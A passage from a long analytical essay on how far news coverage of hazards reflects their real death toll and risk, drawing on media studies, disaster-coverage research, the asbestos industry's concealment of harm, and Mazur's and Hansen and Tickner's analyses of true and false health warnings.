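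Isch's figures are less extreme because his data cover 2001. They imply that a terrorism death got about 11,600 times as many articles as a heart disease death. The Our World in Data figures imply a ratio of about 190,000, sixteen times as high, for the same two causes in the same country.

The ratio for homicide has a milder version of the same problem. Its search terms included "shooting", "killing" and "execution", which also appear in reports about wars. The search for heart disease, as printed, has "hease" in one place, presumably a misspelling of "disease", so it may have missed some articles. But heart disease would have needed about fourteen times as many articles in the Times to match its share of deaths, and a misspelling can't explain a gap of that size. Acisu also repeated the searches on more than 200 American news sources and got similar results. We can safely conclude that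 the news covers homicide and terrorism far out of proportion to the deaths they cause, but the 18,000 figure is not a reliable measure of how far.

### Evidence that coverage follows harm

Freudenburg, Coleman and colleagues (1996), in *Media Coverage of Hazard Events*, came to a very different conclusion. They tested the belief, held by many scientists and engineers, that the media blow risks out of proportion. They took a sample of 128 hazard events that another university had compiled, with a factual summary of each, and looked for what predicted the amount of coverage. The only significant predictors were objective facts, such as the number of casualties and the amount of damage. They did not find that events that stir up strong feelings got more coverage than equally harmful ones that don't, as would be expected if newspapers chased sensation.

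The researchers had not expected this, so they looked for sensationalism in how the stories were presented. A newspaper could give an accident the right amount of space and still frighten people with its headlines, photographs and choice of words. They compared the emotion in the bare summaries with that in the full stories, and the full stories were less emotional on balance, even when the event involved nuclear or toxic hazards. The best-supported explanation was that officials often set the tone of a story, which made the authorities look more responsible than the facts alone suggested. *Media underplay technology hazards* quotes Freudenburg as saying that reporters "may, in fact, be underplaying the dangers inherent to a technological world".

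This is a serious challenge to the idea that coverage is worthless as evidence. The events studied include oil spills, nuclear accidents and plane crashes, the kind people have in mind when they accuse the press of scaremongering about technology. But the study's factual summaries came from Lexis-Nexis, a news database, so the sample probably contained few events that newspapers had ignored. The study could show that worse accidents get more coverage once they are in the news, but not how many bad accidents are never reported. And with only 128 events, the researchers could have missed a modest effect of emotion.

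*Death makes news* (2000) also provides contrary evidence, from American newspaper coverage of cancer, heart disease, AIDS, diabetes, Alzheimer's disease and arthritis between 1977 and 1997. Coverage rose and fell with deaths, and the diseases that killed the most people got the most coverage. This is hard to reconcile with Isch's finding on cancer, but it need not conflict with his comparison across all fourteen risks, because newspapers may cover diseases roughly in proportion to how many people they kill and still give all of them far less space than murder.

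AIDS may also have made the match look better than it usually is, because deaths from AIDS rose and fell steeply in those years. *Whose deaths matter?* (2006) compared seven diseases over nineteen years and warns against generalising from AIDS. In that study, the number of people who suffered from a disease affected how much attention it got, but diseases that mostly burdened Black Americans got less attention.

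Coverage seems to follow deaths most closely during epidemics, when the numbers change quickly. *Death and the Media* (2024) compared weekly counts of newspaper articles about typhoid with weekly deaths in six American cities between 1890 and 1938. Coverage rose when deaths did, though other factors also influenced it. *Local News Online and COVID in the U.S.* (2021) found that the number of deaths nationwide each week best predicted how much local news outlets wrote about COVID, while death rates in their own area did not predict it. People in a county with few deaths could therefore have seen heavy COVID coverage in their local paper because of deaths elsewhere in the country.

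### Severe events and deadly hazards

Freudenburg and colleagues compared individual events, such as two oil spills, while Isch and Our World in Data compared whole hazards, such as heart disease and homicide. Both results could be right if coverage depends on how severe each event is but not on how many people the hazard kills in total.

Suppose a newspaper prints one story for every two deaths in any accident that kills at least five people, and nothing about smaller accidents or illness. In one year, four train crashes kill 6, 10, 24 and 60 people and get 3, 5, 12 and 30 stories. A lung disease kills 20,000 people one at a time and gets none. Coverage is exactly proportional to deaths among the crashes, but not between the two hazards, since trains get 50 stories for 100 deaths and the lung disease gets none for 20,000.

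Singer and Endreny's study tests this explanation well because it allows both comparisons with the same media and methods. Deaths hardly affected coverage across hazards, but stories about hazards with deaths or injuries were longer and more prominent than other hazard stories in both 1960 and 1984. Singer et al. also found, using media from the same two years, that the number of deaths in a natural disaster affected how much coverage it got. Singer and Endreny noticed that the media concentrated on accidents that killed five or more people at once, which, except for car accidents, don't kill many people in a year.

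Deadlier disasters also got more coverage in two much larger studies. Eisensee and Strömberg, in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, examined 5,212 natural disasters outside the United States between 1968 and 2002. American network evening news covered about one in ten. A disaster with ten times as many deaths was about ten percentage points more likely to be covered. Fetzer and Garg (2025), in *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters*, studied 3,769 disasters and 466 news sources in 123 countries, and measured how much more each source wrote about a foreign country in the days after a disaster there. Coverage rose substantially once a disaster had killed more than about 20 people.

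But deaths per event don't fully explain coverage, because disasters with the same death toll get different amounts of it. Fetzer and Garg found that news about a country increased by 7.4 percent on average after an earthquake and by 2.9 percent after a technological accident such as a transport crash. They couldn't detect a reliable increase after floods, droughts or extreme temperatures. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that a food shortage has to kill 38,920 people to have the same chance of coverage as a volcanic disaster that kills one person.

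The ratio of 38,920 equals about 4.6 tenfold increases in deaths, each of which adds about ten percentage points to the chance of coverage. The estimate therefore means that a volcano is about 46 points more likely to make the evening news than a food shortage with the same death toll. That is a big gap, but the ratio is so enormous mainly because extra deaths add so little to the chance of coverage. If each tenfold increase had added 23 points, the same gap would have given a ratio of 100.

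Homicide is another problem for the simple explanation. Most murders kill one person, as most heart attacks do, yet Isch found about a hundred times as many articles per death for homicide. Evidently a death can become news without being part of a mass disaster, but it has to be part of something journalists regard as an event. They regard a shooting as an event and a heart attack as an ordinary death, for reasons other than the number of people killed.

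The explanation therefore holds only in part. Coverage tends to increase with an event's severity, most clearly among events of the same kind. A reader who sees a week of reports about one train crash and a single paragraph about another can reasonably guess that the first was worse. She can't be very confident, because the type of disaster, its death toll and its duration together explained only about 12 percent of the variation in Fetzer and Garg's data. She would learn much less from comparing coverage of train crashes with coverage of floods, and coverage would give her almost no evidence about whether trains kill more people than strokes do.

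This also limits what Freudenburg and colleagues can tell us about technology. Even if newspapers covered every reactor accident in proportion to the damage, readers could judge from the number of stories how serious each accident was, but not how nuclear power compares with alternatives that kill people without any accident.

### Are deaths the right yardstick?

All these comparisons assume that a hazard's death toll indicates how much coverage it should get, or at least how dangerous it is, but both assumptions could be wrong.

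Our World in Data doesn't think newspaper coverage should match the death statistics exactly. Heart disease kills nearly 2,000 Americans a day, and a paper that reported this every morning would bore its readers and, after the first few mornings, tell them nothing new. Murder stories also do more than warn people about murder. For example, they let the public see how the police and courts behave. Editors may therefore have excellent reasons for printing a hundred times as many articles per homicide as per death from heart disease, but the number of articles is still a very poor guide to which is more likely to kill a reader. This doesn't show that readers are in fact misled, and Pachur argues that they mostly aren't.

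Deaths are also a crude measure of harm. Bomlitz and Brezis admit this about their own study and suggest that the burden of illness might be a better measure, though they expect it would make chronic diseases look even more neglected. Counting years of life lost would make newspaper coverage look a little less disproportionate, because murder victims tend to be younger than people who die of heart disease. If the average murder victim loses 40 years of life and the average person who dies of heart disease loses 10, the hundredfold difference in Isch's data shrinks to about 25-fold, which is still large.

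A more interesting objection is that coverage might save lives. If heavy coverage leads people to reduce a hazard, the hazard will kill fewer people, and a researcher who compares the number of stories with the number of deaths will mistake a useful warning for an exaggeration. Eisensee and Strömberg provide good evidence that coverage can change what governments do. Foreign disasters that happened during the Olympic Games were less likely to appear on American television and less likely to receive American relief, although the Olympics have nothing to do with how much help victims need. On average, coverage probably raised the chance of relief by no more than 16 percentage points. For disasters that made the news only when little else was happening, the estimate was around 70 points. If that relief saves lives, coverage lowers the death tolls that researchers later compare it with.

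Something similar could happen at home. In Isch's sample of 1,540 articles, those about sensational risks often discussed policies, such as gun laws, while those about chronic illnesses focused on what individuals could do, such as exercising more. Policies might well prevent some of the deaths from the most-covered risks.

News coverage can't plausibly prevent enough deaths to explain the mismatch, though. For homicide to have as few articles per death as heart disease, there would have to be about a hundred times as many murders, so coverage would need to be preventing 99 percent of the murders that would otherwise happen. Even one of the great successes of public health prevented a smaller share of deaths. *Death and the Media* reports that New York's weekly typhoid death rate fell from 0.33 per 100,000 before the city built the New Croton Dam to 0.06 after further work on its water supply.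 That fall of about 80 percent took dams, a reservoir and an aqueduct, which newspapers may have helped to get built.

The most important objection for new technologies is that past deaths don't measure latent risk, as the Cascadia fault shows. Sixteen terrorism deaths in a quiet year are likewise weak evidence of the chance of a catastrophe. Even so, terrorism would warrant 12 percent of the Times's coverage only if its expected toll were roughly 300,000 Americans a year. That is equivalent to a one-in-ten chance each year of an attack that kills three million people, and hardly anyone thinks the danger is that great. If only a tenth of the articles were about terrorism in the United States, the required chance would fall to one in a hundred. That still seems too high, but we can't rule it out from death statistics, because no such attack has ever happened.

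SARS raises the same difficulty. Whether its coverage was excessive depends on what a reasonable estimate of the risk was at the time, which we can't infer from the final death toll. Bomlitz and Brezis treat SARS as over-reported because SARS and bioterrorism together killed fewer than a dozen Americans in 2003 and generated over 100,000 media reports. But in the spring of 2003, nobody knew how many people a new and contagious virus would kill by the end of the year.

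Judging coverage by deaths can also make bad coverage look good. Singer and Endreny found many stories about the space shuttle in 1984, none of which mentioned that it might be dangerous. No astronaut had yet died on a shuttle flight, so a researcher comparing deaths with warnings would have concluded that the coverage matched the risk. But the shuttle was already dangerous, and in January 1986 Challenger broke apart after launch, killing all seven people on board.

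## What decides how much coverage a hazard gets?

A murder gets a hundred times as many articles as a fatal heart attack because of many small decisions by people who never compare the two. Before a hazard makes headlines, someone has to detect it, a source has to tell reporters about it, and an editor has to judge it newsworthy. The story then competes with the rest of the day's news, and more stories follow only while people stay interested. Coverage would be a good guide to risk if larger risks got through each of these steps more easily, but they only sometimes do.

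### Detection

A hazard gets no coverage until someone notices it. Larger harms are easier to notice, other things being equal, but how distinctive the harm is matters more. In 1971 doctors in Boston linked diethylstilbestrol, a drug that women had taken in pregnancy, to vaginal cancer in their daughters. They needed only eight cases, because this cancer was almost unknown in young women. A chemical that caused 2,000 extra heart disease deaths in the United States each year would do far more harm, but it would raise the national total by only about 0.3 percent, and no individual doctor would see anything unusual.

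People will almost certainly notice a sudden accident that does a lot of harm, such as a large explosion, without any research, but a slow poison can kill thousands of people before anyone suspects it.

### Who tells the reporters?

Reporters seldom measure risks themselves, so they depend on sources. In the New Jersey articles that the EPA's booklet describes, 57 percent of the sources were from government and 15 percent from industry. Academics and other experts who were not involved in the story made up only 6 percent, although they were the least likely to have an agenda.

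For *Risk and the environment reporters*, Sachsman, Simon and Valenti (2004) interviewed 354 journalists who regularly covered the environment in four regions of the United States. They relied most on state and local sources, such as state environment departments and local campaigners. One of the sources they used least was the Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry, a federal body that studies how toxic substances affect health. They also used risk assessment less than any of the other eight angles in the survey, which included business, politics and human interest.

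Across the four regions, 256 of 550 daily newspapers employed an environment reporter, but only 44 of 346 television stations with news operations did. Nearly every paper with a circulation above 60,000 had one, compared with fewer than one in five of the smallest papers in New England and the South. A leaking waste dump near a big city is therefore more likely to have a knowledgeable reporter nearby than an equally dangerous dump near a small town.

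Coverage also depends on how easy a story is to report. *What Is News?* (Harcup and O'Neill, 2001) cites the media researcher Allan Bell, who argued that a story is much more likely to appear if journalists can work from an existing press release or agency report. This favours organisations with press offices. The risk communication consultant Peter Sandman similarly says in *Media Coverage of Risk Controversies* (1994) that a source's skill matters even more than whether it wants to alarm or reassure people, although alarming sources get attention more easily.

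Reporters seek out a plant's safety manager after an accident, even if the manager would rather not talk, but someone has to bring a slow hazard to their attention. According to the booklet, the first person to warn of a risk has to be credible, committed and either very skilled or very lucky. It adds that new technologies almost always begin with favorable "sweetheart coverage" and that the warnings come later, perhaps after the technology has become too well established to remove.

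### How the asbestos industry kept quiet

The people who know most about a danger sometimes have a reason to hide it. Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that manufacturers valued because it doesn't burn. Breathing its dust causes asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, and can cause cancer decades later. In 1930 a British government inquiry reported asbestosis in about a quarter of the workers it examined.

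Five years later, the editor of the American trade magazine *Asbestos* wrote to Sumner Simpson, president of the manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan, hoping to publish something about the disease. The magazine had so far printed nothing about it because Simpson had asked it not to. "I think the less said about asbestos, the better off we are," Simpson wrote to a lawyer at Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos company, and the lawyer agreed.

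The companies also controlled research. In 1936 a group of them agreed to pay for experiments at the Saranac Laboratory in New York State, on condition that they would decide what to publish. By 1943 the laboratory's director, Leroy Gardner, had found tumours in most of a small group of mice that had breathed asbestos dust. The laboratory published its results in 1951, five years after Gardner's death, and the sponsors made sure the report left out the tumours.

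In 1964 the physician Irving Selikoff and his colleagues traced workers through their trade union, without relying on the companies. Of 632 insulation workers, 45 had died of cancer of the lung or its lining, whereas ordinary death rates predicted about seven. Lawyers for sick workers obtained Simpson's letters only in 1977.

Companies have more reason to conceal large risks than small ones, so concealment tends to reduce coverage of the hazards that most need it. A company whose product kills its workers has much more to hide than one whose product causes a mild rash. States have similar motives, as the censorship in Wuhan at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic showed. Still, the asbestos companies did not hide everything. The British inquiry was public, and a reader who searched medical journals would have learned much more than one who relied on the trade press.

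We can't tell from the case how common concealment is. We know about the case because the concealment eventually failed, so it doesn't help us count the cases in which nobody found the letters or the companies that had nothing to hide.

### What editors count as news

The best-known account of how events become news is Galtung and Ruge's *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965). They compared the world to a huge number of radio stations broadcasting at once, and asked which signals would make someone turning the dial stop and listen. They proposed twelve factors, which later researchers called news values.

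One factor is how well an event fits the publication's timetable. A murder can begin and end between two issues of a daily paper, so the next issue can tell the whole story. Building a dam takes years and goes unnoticed, though its inauguration makes the news. This factor alone explains much of the neglect of radon and heart disease. It also favours bad news, because destroying something, such as an airliner, is usually quicker than building it.

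Editors also prefer events in familiar cultures, events involving powerful countries or famous people, and events that they can present as the acts of particular individuals. Galtung and Ruge point out that one interview can be enough for a story about a person, whereas a story about social forces takes many interviews and a lot of data. A hazard with an identifiable victim is therefore easier to cover than one whose victims exist only in statistics. For example, reporters cannot profile the people radon killed last year, because nobody knows which lung cancers it caused.

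Only one of the twelve factors is directly about size. A bigger dam gets more coverage when it opens, and a more violent murder gets bigger headlines. But novelty also matters, and events that happen often stop being surprising. If airliners crashed ten times as often, each crash would probably get less coverage than it does now, so total coverage would rise less than the risk. This helps explain why coverage tracks the severity of events much better than it tracks a hazard's total death toll.

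Galtung and Ruge said they were proposing hypotheses. Harcup and O'Neill (2016), in *What is news?*, looked for news values in 711 lead stories from the news pages of ten British newspapers in November 2014. They classed 62 percent of the stories as bad news, 49 percent as surprising and 47 percent as entertaining. Only 23 percent had magnitude, meaning they involved many people or could have a large effect. Their updated list of news values adds conflict, drama, striking pictures and how likely people are to share a story online. They also widened magnitude to include extreme behaviour and occurrences, such as a man dying in an oven, so a story can now have magnitude even if the event affects few people.

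Editors could strongly prefer large events despite the 23 percent, because small events are so much more common that they could still make up most printed stories. To find out, a researcher needs data on the events that editors rejected. *International News*, a critique in the Journal of Peace Research, argued that most attempts to test Galtung and Ruge's theory had neglected data from outside the media. It added that the theory as a whole might be impossible to disprove. Galtung and Ruge's list includes both unexpectedness and agreement with what people expect, so it can explain almost any story after the fact.

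Eisensee and Strömberg's study of foreign disasters avoids part of this problem, because their list came from a disaster database and included the many disasters that American television ignored.

| Type of disaster | Average deaths per disaster | Share on US network evening news |
|---|---|---|
| Drought | 18,657 | 4% |
| Food shortage | 4,293 | 3% |
| Earthquake | 1,522 | 33% |
| Volcano | 853 | 30% |
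| Storm | 646 | 14% |
| Epidemic | 249 | 2% |

A few catastrophes can greatly raise an average, but the differences between types grew when the researchers controlled for the number of people each disaster killed and affected. Nearer disasters also got more coverage. The researchers estimated that a disaster in Africa had to kill 45 times as many people as a similar one in Europe to have the same chance of coverage. For technological risks, this matters even to an American who wants to know only about dangers to herself, because an accident on another continent may involve a machine that her own town also uses.

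The number of deaths influenced coverage more than the number of survivors in need. A tenfold rise in deaths raised the chance of coverage by ten percentage points, compared with about three for a tenfold rise in injured, homeless or otherwise affected people.

### Is coverage unrelated to seriousness?

Sandman claims that the amount of coverage an environmental risk gets is unrelated to how serious it is for health, and depends instead on ordinary journalistic criteria such as timeliness and human interest. He adds that most of the coverage is about blame, fear and anger, which he calls "outrage", rather than the risk itself, which he calls "hazard". Radon, for example, produces little outrage because it comes out of the ground and nobody is to blame for it.

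The claim is plausible for comparisons between whole hazards, such as radon and toxic waste, but it would be too strong for comparisons between events, since deadlier disasters do get more coverage. The evidence for it is less varied than it looks, because Sandman co-wrote Greenberg and colleagues' study of network news and also wrote the EPA's booklet. But Singer and Endreny independently reached much the same conclusion, using different media and a wider range of hazards.

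Editors also favour claims of danger over claims of safety. In the New Jersey articles, 58 percent of the paragraphs about risk described it as real, 18 percent denied it and 24 percent were mixed or intermediate. According to the EPA's booklet, there would be no story if nobody had alleged a risk. A reader who finds three times as many alarming paragraphs as reassuring ones should therefore not conclude that experts are split three to one, because she would probably see a similar imbalance if the substance were harmless.

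### Competition from other news

In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people. On the same day, a 15-year-old shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta. The American networks covered the shooting extensively on their evening news and ignored the storm. About a year earlier, when there was less competing news, they had covered an Indian storm of similar size. The US ambassador declared the earlier storm a disaster two days later, and its victims received American relief, while the victims of the 1999 storm received none.

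Eisensee and Strömberg wanted to know whether this was part of a pattern. Worse disasters attract both reporters and relief workers, so finding that disasters in the news get more relief would not show that coverage increases relief. They needed something that changed the amount of coverage but was unrelated to how much help the victims needed.

They used two such things: whether the disaster happened around the time of an Olympic Games, and "news pressure", the number of minutes the evening news gave to its top three stories, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster. News pressure averaged just under 8 minutes. On the day of the O. J. Simpson verdict in 1995, the top three stories took 16 and a half minutes.

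After controlling for the country, the type of disaster, the year and the month, they found that a disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and 6 points less likely to receive American relief. When the top three stories took an extra 2.4 minutes, the chance of coverage fell by 4 points and the chance of relief by 3. These effects are large, given that the networks covered only about one disaster in ten and the United States sent relief to about one in five. A disaster during the Olympics needed three times as many deaths as one at another time to have the same chance of relief.

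Milder disasters can't explain the result, because the numbers killed and affected were unrelated to the Olympics and to news pressure. The conclusion about relief also assumes that the Olympics affect relief only through the news, though the Games may have distracted officials directly. When the researchers excluded four Summer Games that had caused political trouble, the drop in relief was just as large, but this doesn't rule out ordinary distraction. The finding about coverage doesn't depend on the assumption about relief, and it is good causal evidence that the amount of coverage changes for reasons unrelated to harm.

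Competition from other news matters most for stories of middling importance. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami would have made the evening news even during the Olympic Games. But a moderate hazard event can go unreported in a busy week or become a major story in a slow one. News pressure was exceptionally low in May and June, so a minor scare had a better chance of national attention then than in September or November.

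A disaster was also about 7 percentage points more likely to make the news if the networks had covered one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days. A sudden run of earthquake stories may therefore mean only that the first story made editors interested in earthquakes.

### How interest fades

A hazard that reaches the front page seldom stays there. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, described an "issue-attention cycle" in American public life. At first, only experts and interest groups worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel confident that the problem can be fixed quickly. Gradually they realise that a solution would cost a lot of money and require sacrifices from people who benefit from the problem, as drivers benefit from the cars that cause smog. Some people become discouraged, some avoid thinking about it and others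 get bored. Another problem takes its place, and the old one receives only occasional attention for a long time afterwards.

According to Downs, a problem is likely to go through this cycle if most people don't suffer from it directly, it results from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it isn't exciting or no longer is. Many technological hazards fit this description.

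If Downs is right, a decline in coverage is very weak evidence that a danger has passed, because people may lose interest when a solution is expensive, even though the danger remains. A sudden rise in coverage doesn't mean that the danger has just grown, either. Downs says that conditions are usually far worse before the public becomes interested than afterwards. His examples are racism, poverty and malnutrition, but the claim may not hold for a new technology, which may become more dangerous as more people use it. His article is an essay with examples rather than a statistical test, so it is better evidence that the cycle can happen than that it usually does.

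Downs thinks that a problem which has been through the cycle usually keeps a higher average level of attention than before, partly because the agencies and programmes created when attention peaked survive. Galtung and Ruge add that once a subject has made headlines, smaller developments can keep it in the news for a while. Ten stories about a familiar hazard may therefore reflect less serious events than the single story that first drew attention to it.

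### Which hazards get through

Airliner crashes, large explosions and deadly earthquakes pass most of these filters easily. They are obvious at once, officials have to talk about them, and they fit into a day's news. A large death toll helps an event pass each filter. Distance and competing stories can still keep moderate events out of the news, especially those in poor countries.

The filters drop slow harms, particularly those that cause common diseases, have no obvious culprit or mainly affect people far away. In the 1990s, Sandman urged journalists to report more on serious health risks that cause little outrage, such as radon, and on uncertain, long-range threats to survival, such as global warming. A lack of coverage is only weak evidence against hazards like these. Suppose an American who never missed the evening news thought there was a 10 percent chance that a disaster had struck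 some foreign country. If we use the shares in the table and ignore false reports, hearing nothing should lower her estimate to about 7 percent for a typical earthquake but only to 9.7 percent for a typical food shortage.

Latent risks have no accidents to report, so journalists usually need a news peg, an event that gives them a reason to write about the subject now. The EPA's booklet gives court battles and regulatory actions as examples. Whether a burst of stories about a latent risk is evidence of danger depends largely on the peg. A leaked company document reporting worker deaths is much more likely if the product is dangerous, but the anniversary of an old accident is not.

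## Did heavily covered warnings about new technologies prove true more often?

Readers who see a warning about a new technology in the news would like to know how often such warnings prove right, and whether heavily covered ones prove right more often. In November 1959, the US health secretary announced that some of that year's cranberries carried traces of a weedkiller suspected of causing cancer, and shops stopped selling cranberries just before Thanksgiving. In 1962, Americans read that thalidomide, a tranquilliser that European women had taken in pregnancy, had left babies with stumps instead of arms and legs. Both warnings received enormous coverage, but only the one about thalidomide has been confirmed.

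### Mazur's 31 warnings

The sociologist Allan Mazur had earlier found that public fear of new technologies is proportional to the amount of coverage. In *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), he looked for early signs of whether an alarm is true by re-examining 31 health warnings from 1948 to 1971. He took them from *Technology and Social Shock*, Edward Lawless's 1977 collection of more than 40 case studies of technical concerns that had been in the news, leaving out cases that didn't involve a serious threat to health. The warnings included asbestos, DDT, birth control pills, the Salk polio vaccine, televisions that leaked radiation and injuries on synthetic turf.

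Mazur chose old cases so that scientists would have had 30 to 50 years to find out who was right. He relied on scientific and government literature and on interviews rather than judging the science himself, and generally accepted the position of bodies such as the US National Academy of Sciences even when some scientists dissented. Where the evidence was still inconclusive, he went by what regulators had decided. Nobody knows whether very low doses of X-rays do any harm, for example, but regulators agree almost unanimously that people should avoid unnecessary exposure, so he counted the early warnings about X-rays as valid.

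The journalist J. W. Anderson, reviewing *True Warnings and False Alarms* in *Resources*, gives the tally as 18 valid warnings and 13 false alarms. The valid warnings included those about thalidomide and the X-ray machines that shoe shops once used to check fit. The X-ray warnings came from scientists who knew that high doses of radiation cause cancer and had no quarrel with the shoe trade.

Later evidence did not support the alarm over cyclamate, an artificial sweetener that three quarters of Americans came to consume in the 1960s. *Looking Back* (Mazur and Jacobson, 1999) recounts how Jacqueline Verrett, a scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration, appeared on NBC's television news on 1 October 1969 and explained that injecting cyclamate into eggs had deformed the chick embryos. Viewers could hardly miss the resemblance to thalidomide. Later that month the government banned cyclamate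 from ordinary food and drink, after 8 of 80 rats fed a mixture of cyclamate and saccharin developed bladder tumours. Scientists later stopped treating chicken eggs as a good test for human birth defects, because a chick embryo has nothing like a mammal's placenta. About twenty new feeding studies found no sign of cancer, even at high doses.

### Hype and truth

Mazur found that hyped warnings "were no more or less likely to be valid" than warnings that got routine treatment. He classed a warning as hyped if its sources or the journalists made unusual efforts to increase coverage. He had expected hype to be a sign of a false alarm.

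Anderson states the result more broadly, writing that neither the character nor the volume of coverage seemed related to whether the claim was true. Including volume goes a little beyond the finding he quotes, because a story can get a lot of coverage without anyone promoting it. But Mazur makes much the same claim about volume, based instead on his own earlier work and Singer and Endreny's.

The result makes sense if people who are right about a danger want publicity as much as people who are wrong. A campaigner will call a press conference whether he has found a real poison or misread a study. In the earlier model, hype raises the chances of hearing true and false alarms by about the same factor, so the likelihood ratio stays near 1.

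Of Mazur's 31 cases, 18 were valid, so a reader who knows nothing else about a warning can start with a 58 percent probability that it is valid. Heavy coverage has a likelihood ratio of 1, which leaves that probability unchanged. The reader should therefore make the same estimate after a week of front pages and a television special as after one sober report on an inside page. Mazur's cases give no more support for dismissing a warning because the press is "hyping" it than for panicking for the same reason.

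Mazur judged whether a hazard was real, not how large the risk was, so warnings about sprained knees on synthetic turf and about asbestos could both count as "valid".

With only 31 cases, chance could easily have shifted these figures. A standard 95 percent interval around 58 percent runs from about 41 to 74 percent. The study could also have missed a moderate connection between hype and truth. If 12 of the true warnings and 6 of the false ones had been hyped, 67 percent of hyped warnings would have been true, compared with 46 percent of the others. In a sample this small, a gap of that size would arise by chance at least one time in four even if hype and truth were unrelated. The study is therefore good evidence that hype is not a strong sign that a warning is true or false, but it can't distinguish a likelihood ratio of 1 from one of about 1.4.

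### The markers that did work

The best marker of a true warning was the source used by the first journalist to report it. Warnings that came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. If each group had produced half of the warnings, a twofold difference would mean that about 77 percent of the scientists' warnings and about 39 percent of the others were true. A layperson can use this marker without expertise, because Mazur checked only whether professional scientists at recognised institutions had done the early research and reported it in recognised publications, not whether the research was sound.

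This is somewhat circular, because he used orthodox scientific bodies to decide which warnings were true and then found that warnings from orthodox scientists were true more often. If the scientific establishment overlooked a real hazard, its researchers would not have warned about it, and its committees would later have judged outsiders' warnings false. The circularity probably makes the marker look somewhat more reliable than it is, but it seems unlikely to explain a twofold difference, since scientists often refute each other's warnings, as they did with cyclamate.

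Warnings were also more likely to be true when the news was not already full of other health threats. Fluoride in drinking water shows how existing public worries can drive coverage. In *Looking Back at Fluoridation*, Mazur (2001) found that opposition and news coverage peaked in the early 1950s and around 1964, when many Americans feared communism and socialised medicine, and again around 1970, when the new environmental movement worried about traces of poison. The peaks followed politics rather than discoveries about fluoride. Expert reviews found no credible evidence that fluoridated water causes cancer, although it does stain some people's teeth.

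Both markers would have led a reader in 1962 to discount Rachel Carson's warning about DDT, though she was right that it harmed birds. Carson, whose *Silent Spring* made the insecticide notorious that year, had scientific training but was writing as a journalist and citizen, not reporting her own research from an institution. Her warning also followed protests against nuclear tests and fluoridation, which Mazur (1996) argues in *Why Do We Worry about Trace Poisons?* had prepared the public for it.

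It is harder to say whether that reader would also have been wrong about the risk to people. Carson's warning made claims about both wildlife and human cancer, so anyone who rates it simply "true" or "false" has to favour one of them. The evidence on cancer has also changed since Mazur's book came out. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classed DDT as "probably carcinogenic to humans".

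### The warnings nobody heard

Every case in the study had become a public controversy. A reviewer of Mazur's book in the magazine Choice pointed out that nobody had made a comparable study of warnings that were neither heeded nor hyped and later proved true. Without one, we can't tell from Mazur's 31 cases how reassuring a lack of coverage should be. His cases would look the same whether the press had missed two other real hazards of the period or 162. If it had missed two, it would have covered 18 out of 20, and silence would have been quite reassuring, but if it had missed 162, it would have covered only one in ten, and silence would have been almost worthless as evidence of safety.

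Selection could also have hidden a connection between hype and truth. A warning could become a controversy because it had strong evidence behind it or because somebody publicised it hard. Weak warnings that nobody publicised were mostly forgotten, so they are missing from the comparison, and the unhyped warnings that remain probably look more reliable than unhyped warnings in general. A warning that becomes a major story may therefore be more likely to be true than one that gets no coverage, even if hyped stories are no more likely to be true than other major stories.

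### Were there only four false alarms?

Thirteen false alarms out of 31 looks like a lot beside the figure in Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of a 2013 report from the European Environment Agency. They collected 88 cases that critics of regulation had called needless scares, and accepted only four. They conclude that the fear of false alarms "is misplaced". Their full list of verdicts divides up as follows:

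| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The arithmetic is correct, but the figures measure how often regulators acted on false alarms, not how often the news reported them. A case counted as a false positive only if officials had acted against the supposed risk and later evidence gave "high confidence" that it didn't exist. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was not counted because no government restricted the vaccine. For newspaper readers, though, it was a clear false alarm, and it led some British parents to leave their children unvaccinated. Counting all 11 unregulated alarms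 as false would raise the total from 4 to 15, or 17 percent. Adding the 32 undecided cases would raise it to 47, or 53 percent.

Which of these figures is most accurate depends largely on how much evidence should be required to judge a suspected hazard harmless. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had at that time listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic. Under such a standard, hardly any warning would count as false. Hansen and Tickner accordingly leave cyclamate undecided, whereas Mazur and Jacobson conclude that it does not cause cancer or birth defects, as people once feared it did.

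Louis Anthony Cox makes the opposite complaint, that the reviewers were too quick to call risks real. His *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) criticizes an earlier version of the study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), which used the same 88 cases. Cox objects that it treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, and disputed statistical associations as proven causes. He argues that even a risk that doesn't exist could count as real under criteria like these.

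The review attributes seven of its alleged false alarms to Mazur and accepts none of them as false alarms. It leaves the cranberry warning undecided and calls two others, mercury in fish and the flavouring monosodium glutamate (MSG), real risks. The verdict on MSG looks doubtful, since the FDA classes MSG as generally safe. But even if both verdicts are right, reclassifying the two warnings as valid would only raise Mazur's share of valid warnings from 58 to 65 percent.

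The list contains only warnings that somebody had already denounced as scares, so 4 out of 88 is not a reliable estimate of the chance that a new warning is false. Some of the denunciations were absurd, such as those of warnings about global warming and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. Even on this list, about a third of the warnings were about real dangers, so hearing that an old alarm was "just a scare" is weak evidence that it was.

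### Dangers that people averted

One of the four accepted cases is the swine flu of 1976. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a virus resembling the one that killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919, and one died. President Ford set out to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people received the vaccine before officials stopped the programme over a possible link to a rare nerve disease. The feared epidemic never came, and vaccination wasn't the reason, because the virus didn't reappear anywhere in the world that winter.

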